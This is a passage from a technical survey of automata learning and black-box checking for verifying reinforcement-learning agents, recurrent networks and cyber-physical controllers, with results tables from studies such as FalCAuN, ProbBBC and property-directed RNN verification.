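The 5% level is optimistic, though. The method checks for significance after every test and stops at the first positive result, so the probability of falsely finding a difference between two equally safe agents grows with the number of tests and clusters. The coverage problem also affects the choice of clusters. A cluster's importance adds up over visits, so the method may leave out a dangerous cluster that the agent rarely enters.

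Differential testing doesn't require an automaton. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first tests an agent for crashes, then uses the recorded episodes to train a second agent, the challenger, without further access to the environment. Both agents start from the same initial state, and the method reports an "optimality issue" whenever the challenger earns more reward. It found an average of 2,518 such issues in each of five environments. Any margin counts, however small, so this isn't a count of serious faults. The method assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, so one run per agent is enough, whereas Muškardin compares failure rates over many runs.

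### Learned states as memory

An agent needs memory when it can't determine the state of the environment from its observations. Before CASTLE, the same group used IOALERGIA to supply that memory in a method they call *Q^A-learning* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*).

Their example is a drinks machine that beeps after a coin and selects tea with probability 0.2 or coffee with probability 0.8. With each further coin, a machine set to tea stays on tea with probability 0.2 and otherwise switches to coffee, while a machine set to coffee stays on coffee. The customer hears only beeps, but can work out that the probability of tea is 0.2 after one coin, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three.

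These probabilities can serve as the states of a new MDP, the *belief MDP*. Each trace leads to exactly one belief, so the belief MDP is a deterministic labelled MDP, and IOALERGIA can in principle learn it. For this machine it has infinitely many states, one for each number of coins, but after three coins the beliefs differ so little that a learner could hardly tell them apart. With other probabilities the belief MDP can be finite. For example, if the first coin gives tea with probability 0.1 and every further coin makes tea and coffee equally likely, two beliefs cover all the beeps.

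Q^A-learning builds on *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table with an estimated future reward for each pair of observation and action. Q^A-learning adds the current state of the learned MDP to each observation. At regular intervals, it relearns the MDP by running IOALERGIA on all episodes so far, then resets the table and refills it by replaying these episodes. After a set number of episodes, it freezes the MDP and updates only the table.

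If a step has no matching transition in the MDP, the agent keeps the last known state and sets a flag. The flag shows that the agent has left the part of the environment the model covers. CASTLE's belief does not indicate this. If the unknown region yields high rewards, the agent goes there more often, and later versions of the MDP include it.

Muškardin and colleagues compared this method with deep reinforcement learning agents whose memory was either the last five observations or a recurrent network. The tests used four small gridworlds and up to 30,000 training episodes. In the first two worlds, the agent observes only which room it is in, and in the second, different rooms look the same. In the gravity world, a force pulls the agent down at half of its steps until the agent touches a switch. In the maze, the agent observes only whether it has hit a wall or reached the goal. The table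 shows the average number of steps to the goal.

| World | Shortest possible | Q^A-learning | Last five observations, best agent | Recurrent network, best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Office with identical rooms | 12 | 18 | never reached | never reached |
| Gravity | 18 | 18 | 75 | 75 |
| Maze | 20 | 32 | never reached | never reached |

In the gravity world, the other agents always moved up and reached the goal in about half of the tests. Q^A-learning needed 16,000 episodes for the identical rooms and 27,000 for the maze, because IOALERGIA needs many traces to separate beliefs that look alike. These results are from each method's best training run, so they indicate what the method can achieve but not how reliably.

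Q^A-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit if the belief MDP is finite and the agent never stops trying every action in every situation. The agent meets the second condition by occasionally taking a random action during training.

### Controllers extracted from recurrent policies

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied automata learning to the agent instead of the environment. They train a recurrent network as a policy, record its behaviour, and learn a *finite-state controller* that imitates it. The controller has a small number of memory nodes. At each step it reads an observation, picks an action at random from a distribution that depends on the current node and the observation, and moves to its next node.

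The environment in this work is a known finite MDP with partial observations (a POMDP). Combining it with the controller gives a finite Markov chain, with no actions left to choose, so the model checker Storm can calculate the controller's exact expected reward or probability of success. The calculation covers every situation the controller can reach, including those absent from the recordings.

The result applies to the controller and not to the network, so the safe course is to replace the network with the controller. The result also requires the environment's exact transition probabilities. For a neural simulator, someone would first have to learn a finite model, and the result would have the same gaps in coverage as that model.

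Hudák and colleagues compared two ways of extracting the controller. The first is ALERGIA, adapted to learn stochastic Mealy machines. They replaced its Hoeffding test with a chi-squared test, which distinguishes nodes better and gives slightly larger controllers.

The second is a new network that they call a *self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network* (SIG). It learns to predict the original policy's actions, but its memory has to pass through a narrow layer with one entry per node. If $p$ is the vector of scores that the network gives to the possible next nodes, the layer outputs

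$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right),$$

where softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the output spreads over several nodes, so small changes in the scores have a small effect and training can proceed by gradients. As the temperature falls, the output approaches a random choice of a single node. After training, one feeds every combination of node and observation into the network and writes down the resulting actions and next nodes.

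Both methods received the same data, just over a million steps (4,001 from each of 256 parallel simulations). The table gives the interquartile mean over ten training runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. Higher values are better, and in the last three tasks they are probabilities of success. The planner is SAYNT, which searches for a controller using the environment's model. The network's values are estimated from simulations, while the controllers' values are exact.

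| Task | States | Planner | Network | ALERGIA (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
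| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers performed almost as well as the networks, and on the five larger tasks both kinds beat the planner. SIG was significantly better than ALERGIA on the rocks, network and intercept tasks and about equal on the others. In the maze, a three-node controller did as well as ALERGIA's 20-node one, so most of the distinctions ALERGIA found between nodes hardly affected the reward.

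The size of ALERGIA's controllers depends on the data, while the user sets an upper limit on the size of SIG's. ALERGIA's larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify. The comparison favours SIG somewhat, because Hudák and colleagues chose its size limit based on experience with the tasks but did not tune ALERGIA's settings. If the network behaves exactly like some finite controller, ALERGIA finds that controller given unlimited data, a theoretical guarantee that SIG lacks.

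SIG's method of extracting the controller also extrapolates to fill gaps. The evade task has about 158,000 possible observations, so three nodes give about 474,000 combinations, and a million recorded steps can't have covered them all well. Here the exact calculation accounts for bad guesses, since each one lowers the controller's value if the controller can reach the combination where it applies.

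Extraction was harder when one controller had to work in many environments. Each task was a family of 140 to 12,000 environments with the same actions and observations, and a controller's score was its value in the environment where it did worst. On a task with moving obstacles, ALERGIA's controllers scored −159 and SIG's scored −87, while controllers from an earlier planning method scored −2,114. On the two smallest tasks, the planning method did better than both.

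On one of the larger tasks, which involves avoiding obstacles, the performance gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of SIG without the narrow layer, so that its memory could take continuous values. This version performed as well as the original network, which means that the recordings contained enough information to imitate the policy and that the loss came from the limit of ten memory nodes.

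## Black-box checking

Hudák and colleagues could use the controller they had checked in place of the network. If the network itself stays in use, a model checker's result for an extracted automaton is only a prediction about the network. *Black-box checking* tests such predictions while the learner is still building the automaton. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, developed it for people who have to test a system without seeing its design. It joins a learner such as $L^*$, a model checker and a conformance test in one loop:

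1. The learner runs output queries until it has a hypothesis.
2. The model checker searches the hypothesis for a run that breaks the property.
3. If it finds one, replay the same inputs on the system. If the system gives the outputs that the hypothesis predicted, this is a violation, and the search ends.
4. If the system gives different outputs, the inputs form a separating word. The learner uses it to improve the hypothesis, and the loop returns to step 2.
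5. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, run a conformance test. A separating word goes to the learner, and the loop returns to step 2. If the test finds none, report that there is no known violation.

Black-box checking can test two properties of the simulated tank of depth 10: "ten fills in a row always set off the alarm" and "two alarms never come in a row". The first hypothesis of $L^*$ has one state and never sounds the alarm, so the model checker returns ten fills, each with the output "ok", as a counterexample to the first property. On the simulator, the tenth fill sets off the alarm, so the ten fills are a separating word, which short random tests seldom find. $L^*$ uses this word to build the correct machine, which has ten states. In that machine, eleven fills give two alarms in a row, and the simulator confirms this violation of the second property without any conformance tests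 having been run.

The property helped because it concerned behaviour that the hypothesis modelled incorrectly. If "the alarm never sounds" were the only property, the one-state hypothesis would pass the model checker at once, and finding its error would depend on the conformance test.

### What each verdict is worth

A violation is a run that the system actually produced, so it remains valid even if the rest of the hypothesis is wrong. The hypothesis was used only to choose which inputs to try. For a safety property of a deterministic system, the violation is valid without any assumption about the number of states or the distribution of inputs.

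The verdict "no violation found" is only as strong as the last conformance test. After a complete suite, it depends on the bound on the number of states. After a PAC test with error $\varepsilon$, violations may still have a total probability of up to $\varepsilon$ under the sampled distribution. Guided tests give no bound on this probability. The tank's one-state hypothesis passed the earlier PAC test more often than not, so black-box checking of "the alarm never sounds" with that test would usually give the wrong verdict.

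Peled and colleagues prove that, for a system with $p$ inputs and at most $n$ states, any deterministic procedure that always answers correctly needs on the order of $p^{n-1}$ inputs in the worst case. A cleverer procedure therefore can't avoid the long search needed for a reliable "no". The proof uses systems like the keypad with a six-digit code. If a procedure enters fewer than a million digits and concludes that the keypad never opens, it has missed at least one code, and a keypad with that code would have responded in the same way.

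They regard such systems as pathological. If the next state and output are drawn at random for every state and input, the loop finds a violation, if one exists, in polynomial time for almost all machines. Trained networks can fall between these extremes. Muškardin's network for the third Tomita grammar agreed with the five-state automaton on tens of thousands of random words before one revealed a difference.

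Step 3 is less reliable when the system is random. If the four-level tank's valve sticks on one fill in ten, a replay of "five fills give two alarms" fails at least 27% of the time, although the violation is real. A learner that treats the failed replay as a separating word then makes a correct hypothesis wrong. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) adapts the loop to random systems by learning an MDP, and *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) adapts it to continuous signals.

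### Endless runs and the bound on states

The original method also covers properties that only an endless run can break, such as "if someone fills the tank forever, the alarm eventually sounds". The one-state hypothesis breaks this property, and the model checker gives the counterexample as a loop that repeats fill/ok forever, which nobody can replay in full.

Peled and colleagues solve this by assuming a known bound $n$ on the number of states and replaying the loop $n+1$ times. If the outputs match every time, the system must have been in the same state at the end of two different rounds, because it has at most $n$ states. It can repeat the rounds between those two points forever, so the violation is real.

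If the bound is too low, the method can report a false violation, even though a violation is the stronger of its two verdicts. With a bound of four, it fills the tank of depth 10 five times, gets "ok" each time and reports a violation, but the tenth fill would have set off the alarm. A low bound also weakens "no violation found", since a complete test suite for up to nine states accepts the machine that never sounds the alarm.

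A bound that is too high costs time, though mainly when there is nothing to find. Let $l$ be the true number of states and $m$ the number of states in the property's automaton. The running time is at most of the order

$$l^3p^l + l^2mn \;\text{ if there is a violation, and }\; l^3p^l + l^3p^{\,n-l+1} + l^2mn \;\text{ if there is none.}$$

The conformance test first assumes that the system has as many states as the hypothesis, then allows for one more state at a time. If the system has a violation, the loop finds it before the test gets far beyond $l$ states. Otherwise, the test has to continue up to $n$ states. For the tank, with $l = 10$ and $p = 2$, the factor $p^{n-l+1}$ is 2,048 for $n = 20$ and about 2 billion for $n = 40$.

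Without a bound on the number of states, one can run the checking loop for as long as time permits. Any safety violation it finds is still certain to be real. If it finds none, either the system satisfies the property, or its size and its shortest violation exceed a limit that depends on the time spent. When the reported violation is an endless run that repeats a cycle, and the system completes the cycle $r$ times in testing, either the violation is real or the system has more than $r$ states.

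Meijer and van de Pol removed the bound differently, by comparing the system's internal states, as Pellen and colleagues describe in their 2026 evaluation. The variant saves the state after each round of the loop. If two saved states are equal, the system will repeat the loop forever, so a reported violation is certain whatever the system's size. Pellen and colleagues object that a system whose states can be compared is not truly a black box, and they restrict their own experiments to safety properties.

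A recurrent network meets this requirement more easily than most software, because its hidden state is a vector that anyone running the network can copy. But the two states must be exactly equal. In the earlier example with $h_{t+1} = h_t/2 + u_t$, an endless sequence of 1s moves the state towards 2, and 32-bit rounding makes it exactly 2 after 25 steps, so the comparison finds a repeat at the next step. A state with hundreds of entries may take much longer to repeat, or may go through a very long cycle. Accepting two nearly equal states would bring back the uncertainty, since the simulator that drifts for 500 steps before its alarm goes wrong may change very little from one step to the next. For a transformer, the state is the history, which grows with every input, so no two states are equal until the context window is full.

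### How much early checking saves

According to Pellen and colleagues, most users of black-box checking skip its central idea and instead learn the full model first, checking properties only on the result. To measure the drawback of this, Pellen and colleagues used 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers, with safety properties for each. The models violate 310 of these properties in total.

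None of these systems is neural. Pellen and colleagues simulated each one from a Mealy machine that earlier studies had learned from it, instead of running the original software. They estimate that the experiments, which took six days, would have taken decades on the real implementations. Every simulated target was therefore a finite, deterministic machine, without any defects that the earlier learning had missed.

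Pellen and colleagues used the $L^\#$ learner with randomly generated conformance tests and repeated each experiment 50 times. In the table, DTLS is a protocol that encrypts internet traffic, and RERS is a verification competition whose 2019 industrial track used controllers from the chip-machine maker ASML. The last column compares the number of queries needed to find a violation with the number needed to learn the full model, and includes only the models that could be learned in full.

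| Systems | Models | States, average | Violated properties | Queries compared with full learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluetooth devices | 8 | 8 | 1 | 12% |
| SSH servers, older versions | 3 | 42 | 6 | under 1% |
| SSH servers, newer versions | 3 | 34 | 11 | 3% |
| DTLS clients | 16 | 85 | 66 | 2% |
| DTLS servers | 17 | 91 | 44 | 5% |
| RERS controllers | 30 | 433 | 182 | 3% |

Over all 118 violations in the completed models, the loop needed on average 3% of the queries that full learning needed, and never more than 53%. The saving would probably be larger in practice, because here both methods stopped as soon as the hypothesis matched the known model, and full learning skipped its last conformance test. When researchers learned a model of a real SSH server, that test took about half of the two days.

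The loop saved almost no queries when there was no violation to find. On 43 models that satisfy at least one of their properties, it used about 121,000 queries to finish, while learning alone used about 122,000. When a property holds, the loop still has to learn the model and test it, and the property doesn't shorten either step.

The loop found 186 violations in systems that were too large to learn in full. This is the most relevant result for neural networks, which may have no finite model at all. One RERS controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it breaks 5 of its 17 properties. Over all case studies, the hypotheses had 17 states on average when the loop found a violation, while the systems had 210 on average.

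Pellen and colleagues report that black-box checking found 96% of the violations in the RERS controllers, but this figure seems to count a violation as found if any of the 50 repetitions found it. A single repetition missed 32 of the 310 violations on average, all of them in the RERS controllers, so a user who ran the method once would have found about 82% of the 182 violations there. The RERS properties were generated automatically, while the protocol properties came from published standards.

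Pellen and colleagues added a *runtime monitor* to the loop. The monitor checks the outputs of every query against the property, including queries from the learner and the conformance test. Without it, a learner may pass through a violation and record it as an ordinary transition. With eleven fills, for example, a monitor would report two alarms in a row immediately, while the original loop would first build a hypothesis, check it and replay the run. The loop found the same 304 violations with and without the monitor. With the monitor, it needed on average 79% as many queries to find a violation, but the effect varied widely, and in the worst case it needed 125% as many.

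The increase is possible because the loop checks several properties at once. When the monitor finds a violation of one property early, the loop drops that property, and the model checker stops producing separating words from it that might have helped with the remaining properties.

Pellen and colleagues also compared the loop with random testing based on the properties alone, without learning. Random testing found 32 of 48 violations, although it could run ten times as many tests as the loop had queries. Black-box checking found all 48, but this was guaranteed because Pellen and colleagues had chosen violations that it finds with moderate effort. It is more informative to compare the methods on the 32 violations that both found, for which the loop needed about 1,200 inputs on average and random testing about 127,000.

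### Recurrent networks that accept forbidden words

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues applied the loop to recurrent networks that accept or reject words. A DFA specifies which words are allowed, and a network violates the specification if it accepts any other word.

The loop is the same except for the conformance test, which draws random words and checks only for those that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The opposite disagreement doesn't matter here, because a violation is a forbidden word that the network accepts. When the loop reaches this test, the hypothesis accepts only allowed words, so it rejects every violation. The violations are therefore among the words the test checks for, and if those words have probability below $\varepsilon$, so do the violations.

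For the experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five input letters, and trained an LSTM on each until it was right on more than 95% of its training words. They made the specifications by turning some of each DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones, which gave 138 pairs of a network and a specification. They compared three methods, with a limit of ten minutes for each pair:

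| Method | Pairs with a violation found | Average time | Average queries | Average length of the violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed loop | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Random sampling alone, also called *statistical model checking*, draws words until it finds a violation or has drawn enough for its guarantee. It found the most violations. Learning an automaton first did badly because it had to refine its automata in places unrelated to the specification. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed loop.

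The loop's speed advantage over sampling is less clear than it appears from the table. With the chosen error and risk, both 0.0005, the stated formula for sampling requires about 16.6 million words, while the formula for the loop's first conformance test requires about 16,600. At the average pace in the table, a network can process about 1.9 million words in ten minutes, so if the experiments followed the formula, sampling could not finish in that time on a pair without a violation. The 16 pairs where sampling found no violation would then account for about three quarters of its total time. On the other pairs, sampling would have taken about 25 seconds on average, not much more than the loop.

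The table also shows that a sound guarantee can accompany a wrong verdict. The loop missed at least 13 violations that sampling found. If the averages cover all 138 pairs, an average of 21 seconds means that at most four runs reached the time limit, so in at least nine cases the loop must have reported that a network satisfied its specification when it did not. The guarantee allows this because it means only that violations are rarer than one word in 2,000 under the sampled distribution, and sampling checked far more than 2,000 words.

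The loop's violations were much shorter, which makes them easier to understand. The hypothesis can also help to generalise them. In one case, the network wrongly accepted *abcee*, and the hypothesis had a loop that read *abce*. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated *abce* up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 words. They call such a pattern a *faulty flow*, and automated the search for it:

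1. Run the specification and the hypothesis side by side, as in model checking.
2. Follow the violation through them, and find the loops that start at each point on the way.
3. Repeat each loop between 1 and 100 times inside the violation, and run the resulting words on the network.
4. Report a faulty flow if more than 20 of the 100 words are violations.

They found faulty flows in 81 of the 109 cases. Each word in a flow is a violation confirmed on the network, so these results don't depend on any guarantee about the hypothesis.

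In a second experiment, networks learned to recognise contact sequences, chains of people through which an infection could pass. Khmelnitsky and colleagues built the training data from recorded meetings in schools, workplaces, a hospital and households, and the networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The specification allowed any chain in which each person had met the next, regardless of the order of the meetings.

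The property-directed loop found a violation in all seven networks, using a two-state hypothesis and taking 0.41 seconds on average. Sampling took 0.48 seconds, so these violations were easy to find. All seven violations from the loop were chains of two people who had never met. The training paths were 5 to 15 people long, so the networks weren't trained on chains that short. The violations are real, and a contact-tracing app would have to handle chains of two, but they don't contradict the 99% figure, which applies to longer chains.

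### Learning only the mistakes

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine directly learn the set of violations, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids, without building an automaton of the network. They answer a membership query by running the word on the network and checking it against the property. They replace equivalence queries with tests on random words, which give a PAC guarantee.

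The learner only has to model the network's violations of the property, not behaviour unrelated to it. A network may have no equivalent finite automaton, but if it satisfies the property, its set of violations is empty, and a one-state DFA that rejects every input describes that set exactly.

If the learned set of violations is empty, the probability that the network breaks the property has a proven upper bound. If the set isn't empty, *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* states that the network certainly breaks the property. This follows because $L^*$ makes a state accepting only after a membership query has shown that a particular word leading to it is a violation. The rest of the set is a generalisation, so other words in it may not be violations.

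The drawback is that the model checker can no longer supply runs to test. Suppose a faulty simulator of the tank of depth 10 never sounds the alarm, and the property is "ten fills in a row always set off the alarm". The property-directed loop builds its one-state hypothesis from six short runs, the model checker returns ten fills, and the seventh run confirms the violation. A learner of violations starts with the empty set, which contains no run to try. It has to test random words until one contains ten fills in a row, and a random word of length 10 does so with probability 1 in 1,024. Once it finds one, it can learn the 11-state automaton that accepts exactly the sequences with ten fills in a row, which describes every way the simulator breaks the property.

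## Falsifying controllers with learned automata

A test that doesn't violate a property usually doesn't help choose the next one, but when a simulator returns numbers, its output can show how close the run came to a violation. For example, a run in which the water reaches 89% of a tank's capacity and one in which it never exceeds 20% both satisfy "the level stays below 90%", but a small change to the first is much more likely to violate the property. Falsification tools for cars and aircraft measure how close each run comes to a violation and search for runs that come closer. FalCAuN, a tool by Masaki Waga, combines such a search with black-box checking.

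### Robustness

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a version of LTL for numerical signals. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number, as in "level < 0.9", and its operators can carry time limits, so $\Box_{[0,20]}$ means "always during the first 20 seconds". The *robustness* of a formula on a trace is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. In discrete time, these rules define it:

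- For $y < c$ the robustness is $c - y$, and for $y > c$ it is $y - c$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the steps it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For "the level stays below 0.9", the robustness is therefore $\min_t\,(0.9 - \text{level}_t)$. Suppose a trace has the levels 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.60. The margins are 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.30, so the robustness is 0.05 and the trace satisfies the property. If the third level were 0.95, the robustness would be −0.05 and the trace would violate the property. A robustness of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether a property holds, because a trace that peaks at 0.9 violates "below 0.9" and satisfies "at most 0.9", but has robustness 0 for both.

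Falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The user describes the input signal by a few numbers, such as 30 valve settings. An optimiser simulates a signal, computes the robustness, changes the settings and repeats until the robustness falls below zero or time runs out.

The search works badly where the robustness barely changes. For example, if a property requires a minimum speed whenever a car is in third gear, small changes to the pedals hardly affect the robustness while the car is in other gears. Differences in units also cause difficulty. If a property requires that the level stays below 0.9 or the pump stays below 100 degrees, and the margins are 0.05 and 40, the robustness is 40 and no change in the level can lower it. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call this the *scale problem* in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, which covers an annual competition between falsification tools.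 ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids it by choosing one part of the formula at a time to minimise.

### Robustness-guided black-box checking

Ordinary falsification starts from scratch for each new property. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga learns a Mealy machine from earlier simulations and can check it against many properties.

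FalCAuN needs a mapper with finite alphabets. In Waga's experiments, a car's throttle and brake were each either off or at their maximum, which gave four input symbols. The output symbols were the ranges between the thresholds in the properties. If the properties mention speeds of 75 and 100, for example, there are three speed ranges. Checking a new property with a different threshold may therefore require a finer output alphabet than the existing machine has.

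FalCAuN runs the usual black-box checking loop on all the properties together and drops each one once it has a confirmed violation. It uses a different conformance test, though. When the hypothesis satisfies all the remaining properties, FalCAuN searches for a separating word by minimising the robustness of each property on the simulator.

This search relies on the fact that if the simulator violates a property that the hypothesis satisfies, every input that causes the violation is also a separating word. Steering towards low robustness therefore concentrates the tests where such a word is likely to be. FalCAuN also compares the outputs on every run, so any difference it finds gives a separating word, even if the run doesn't violate the property.

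Waga tried two search methods. *Hill climbing* makes 60 copies of each input sequence, changes one randomly chosen symbol in each copy, and keeps the five sequences with the lowest robustness. It can get stuck when no single change lowers the robustness. The *genetic algorithm* works with 150 sequences and also combines parts of different sequences, so it is less likely to get stuck.

Suppose a simulator returns the water level, a fill adds one unit, a drain removes one, and the property requires the level to stay below 20 during 20 inputs. Only 20 fills in a row violate it, about one word in a million. A typical random word contains ten drains. Hill climbing can replace them one by one because each good replacement raises the peak level, so it needs roughly ten rounds of 300 runs. If the simulator returned only "ok" or "alarm", every word without an alarm would score the same, and the search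 would be no better than random.

### Comparison with Breach and random testing

Waga tested FalCAuN on a model of an automatic transmission in Simulink, a program for simulating engineered systems. The model takes throttle and brake signals and returns speed, engine rotation and gear. Each set of properties contained variants of one requirement with different thresholds. Waga compared FalCAuN with Breach, an established falsification tool, which used an evolutionary optimiser and could choose any throttle and brake values.

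The table leaves out five sets that are subsets of the one in the sixth row. It gives the average number of properties violated over ten runs and the average minutes taken to find the violations. "Random tests only" uses no automaton, while "loop, random" is black-box checking with unguided conformance tests.

| Requirement | Properties | Random tests only | Loop, random | Loop, genetic | Breach | Minutes, genetic | Minutes, Breach |
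| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 69 | 12 |
| Minimum speed in third gear | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 74 | 0.2 |
| Speed leaves a given range in time | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13 | 22 |
| Speed stays low at first, or is high at second 28 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 163 | 22 |
| Engine rotation doesn't drop suddenly | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 134 | 6 |
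| A slow car doesn't become fast within seconds | 36 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 8 | 36 |
| A new gear stays engaged for a while | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 2 | 0.4 |

Across all the sets, the genetic version falsified an average of 77.8 of the 85 properties, compared with 64.6 for Breach and 38.7 for random testing alone. The loop with random conformance tests falsified 76.8, so most of the advantage came from the automaton and the model checker. Robustness guidance mainly made the results more reliable. On two of the smaller sets, the averages and standard deviations for the unguided loop are consistent with one run in ten finding nothing. Hill climbing falsified 73.9, fewer than the unguided tests, mainly because it often failed on the engine rotation properties.

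The time limits favoured FalCAuN on some sets. It had four hours for each set, whereas Breach had 15 minutes for each property, or 90 minutes for the six engine rotation properties. More time might not have helped Breach much, since its optimiser stops when there is no slope to follow. FalCAuN's advantage is clearer on the gear properties in the last row, because the loop falsified all 12 in about two minutes.

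Reusing the machine saves time when there are many similar properties. As Waga increased the slow-car set from 2 to 18 properties, the genetic version's time stayed between 3 and 4 minutes, while Breach's rose from 3 to 12 minutes.

FalCAuN's results in the competition were more uneven. Each tool had ten attempts per property, of up to 1,500 simulations each. One transmission property requires the speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. FalCAuN found a violation in all ten attempts after 448 simulations, while uniform random testing never found one. But FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the dynamics and computes the worst case in it, needed only about five simulations. On another property, which limits the early speed if the engine turns slowly throughout, random testing succeeded in all ten attempts and FalCAuN in none. FalCAuN could set the throttle only to 0, 50 or 100, so its input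 alphabet may not allow a violation.

Discrete time also makes the violations FalCAuN finds less reliable. Khandait and colleagues report that an independent check could not confirm some of them. For example, if a property requires that two cars eventually reach a certain distance, they may reach it between two observed points, and FalCAuN then reports a violation that never happened. If a property requires a value to always stay within a limit, the tool can miss a brief excess between two points. The current version considers the highest and lowest values between observed points, which solves the problem for formulas without nested temporal operators.

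### Strengthened specifications

Checking a property on a small Mealy machine is much quicker than running a conformance test. In *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) therefore check a hypothesis that satisfies the property against stricter versions of the property before they run the conformance test.

Suppose the property is that the level stays below 0.9 for the first five seconds, and the hypothesis satisfies it. A stricter version requires this for the first 30 seconds. If the hypothesis violates the stricter version at second 20, the model checker returns the violating run, and one simulation shows whether the simulator does the same. If it doesn't, the run is a separating word. If it does, the stricter version is of no further use, and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm runs the conformance test only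 when none of the selected stricter versions gives a separating word.

Rewriting rules produce the stricter versions automatically. They turn "or" into "and", "eventually" into "always", or "within ten steps" into "within five steps", and they lengthen the period that "always" covers. The algorithm tries the strictest versions first, then moves towards the original.

Shijubo and colleagues tested this on the same transmission model with five properties, 50 runs for each and a limit of four hours per run. Both versions used the genetic algorithm.

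| Property | Minutes, original FalCAuN | Minutes, strengthened | Simulations, original | Simulations, strengthened | Timeouts, original and strengthened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 9,471 | 6,665 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 78.7 | 54.9 | 27,363 | 19,066 | 13 and 5 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 6,306 | 6,069 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2,323 | 957 | 0 and 0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2,003 | 1,785 | 0 and 0 |

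The saving on property 2 is probably larger than the averages suggest. The standard deviations are too small for the averages to include runs that reached the four-hour limit, and the original version had more such runs. On properties 3 and 5, the difference of about 5% is well within the variation between runs.

Property 4 gained most because it contains an "until", which the rules turn into four useful stricter formulas. Most stricter versions of property 3 require two unusual conditions at almost the same moment, so they are also hard to falsify. Property 5 was already easy to falsify, so the time spent on extra model checking cancelled out much of the gain.

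### Random systems

For a system with random outcomes, the question is how likely the property is under the best or worst scheduler. In *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, the same three researchers adapt the loop to estimate the highest probability with which a formula can hold. To look for failures, the user writes a formula that describes the failure. The method, ProbBBC, works in three phases:

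1. Learn an MDP with the sampling-based $L^*$.
2. Compute the scheduler that gives the formula the highest probability in this MDP.
3. Run the scheduler on the real system many times and count how often the formula holds. Use a statistical test to decide whether this frequency fits the computed probability.

The scheduler needs the current state, which can't be observed in the real system, so ProbBBC tracks it by following each run in the learned MDP. If the test finds a difference, ProbBBC looks for a trace on which the MDP and the system differ and passes it to the learner. If the test finds no difference, or ProbBBC finds no such trace, it compares the MDP and the system on random inputs and stops if this comparison also finds no difference.

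The earlier pump simulator shows how the test's ability to detect an error depends on the number of trials. The automaton learned from a small log predicted a 75% chance of a crash in ten consecutive runs, compared with 92% in the simulator. In 100 trials, the automaton predicts 75 crashes and the simulator would produce about 92, far more than chance would explain. In 20 trials, the counts would be 15 and about 18, a difference the test could easily miss.

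The test covers only the scheduler that looks best in the learned MDP. As with CASTLE, it therefore misses actions whose probabilities the MDP underestimates, and only the random comparison might reveal them. The measured frequency thus supports an approximate lower bound on the highest probability, but not an upper bound.

Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga compared ProbBBC with an earlier method by Aichernig and Tappler on simulated benchmarks from previous work on learning and testing MDPs. The earlier method learns passively, using a variant of ALERGIA, from traces that mostly follow the best scheduler found so far. ProbBBC's estimates were usually close to the true probabilities, and it tended to find better schedulers, especially where the outputs revealed little about the state. The earlier method often failed to improve on a mediocre scheduler because it kept collecting most of its traces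 from that scheduler.

### Neural networks in the loop

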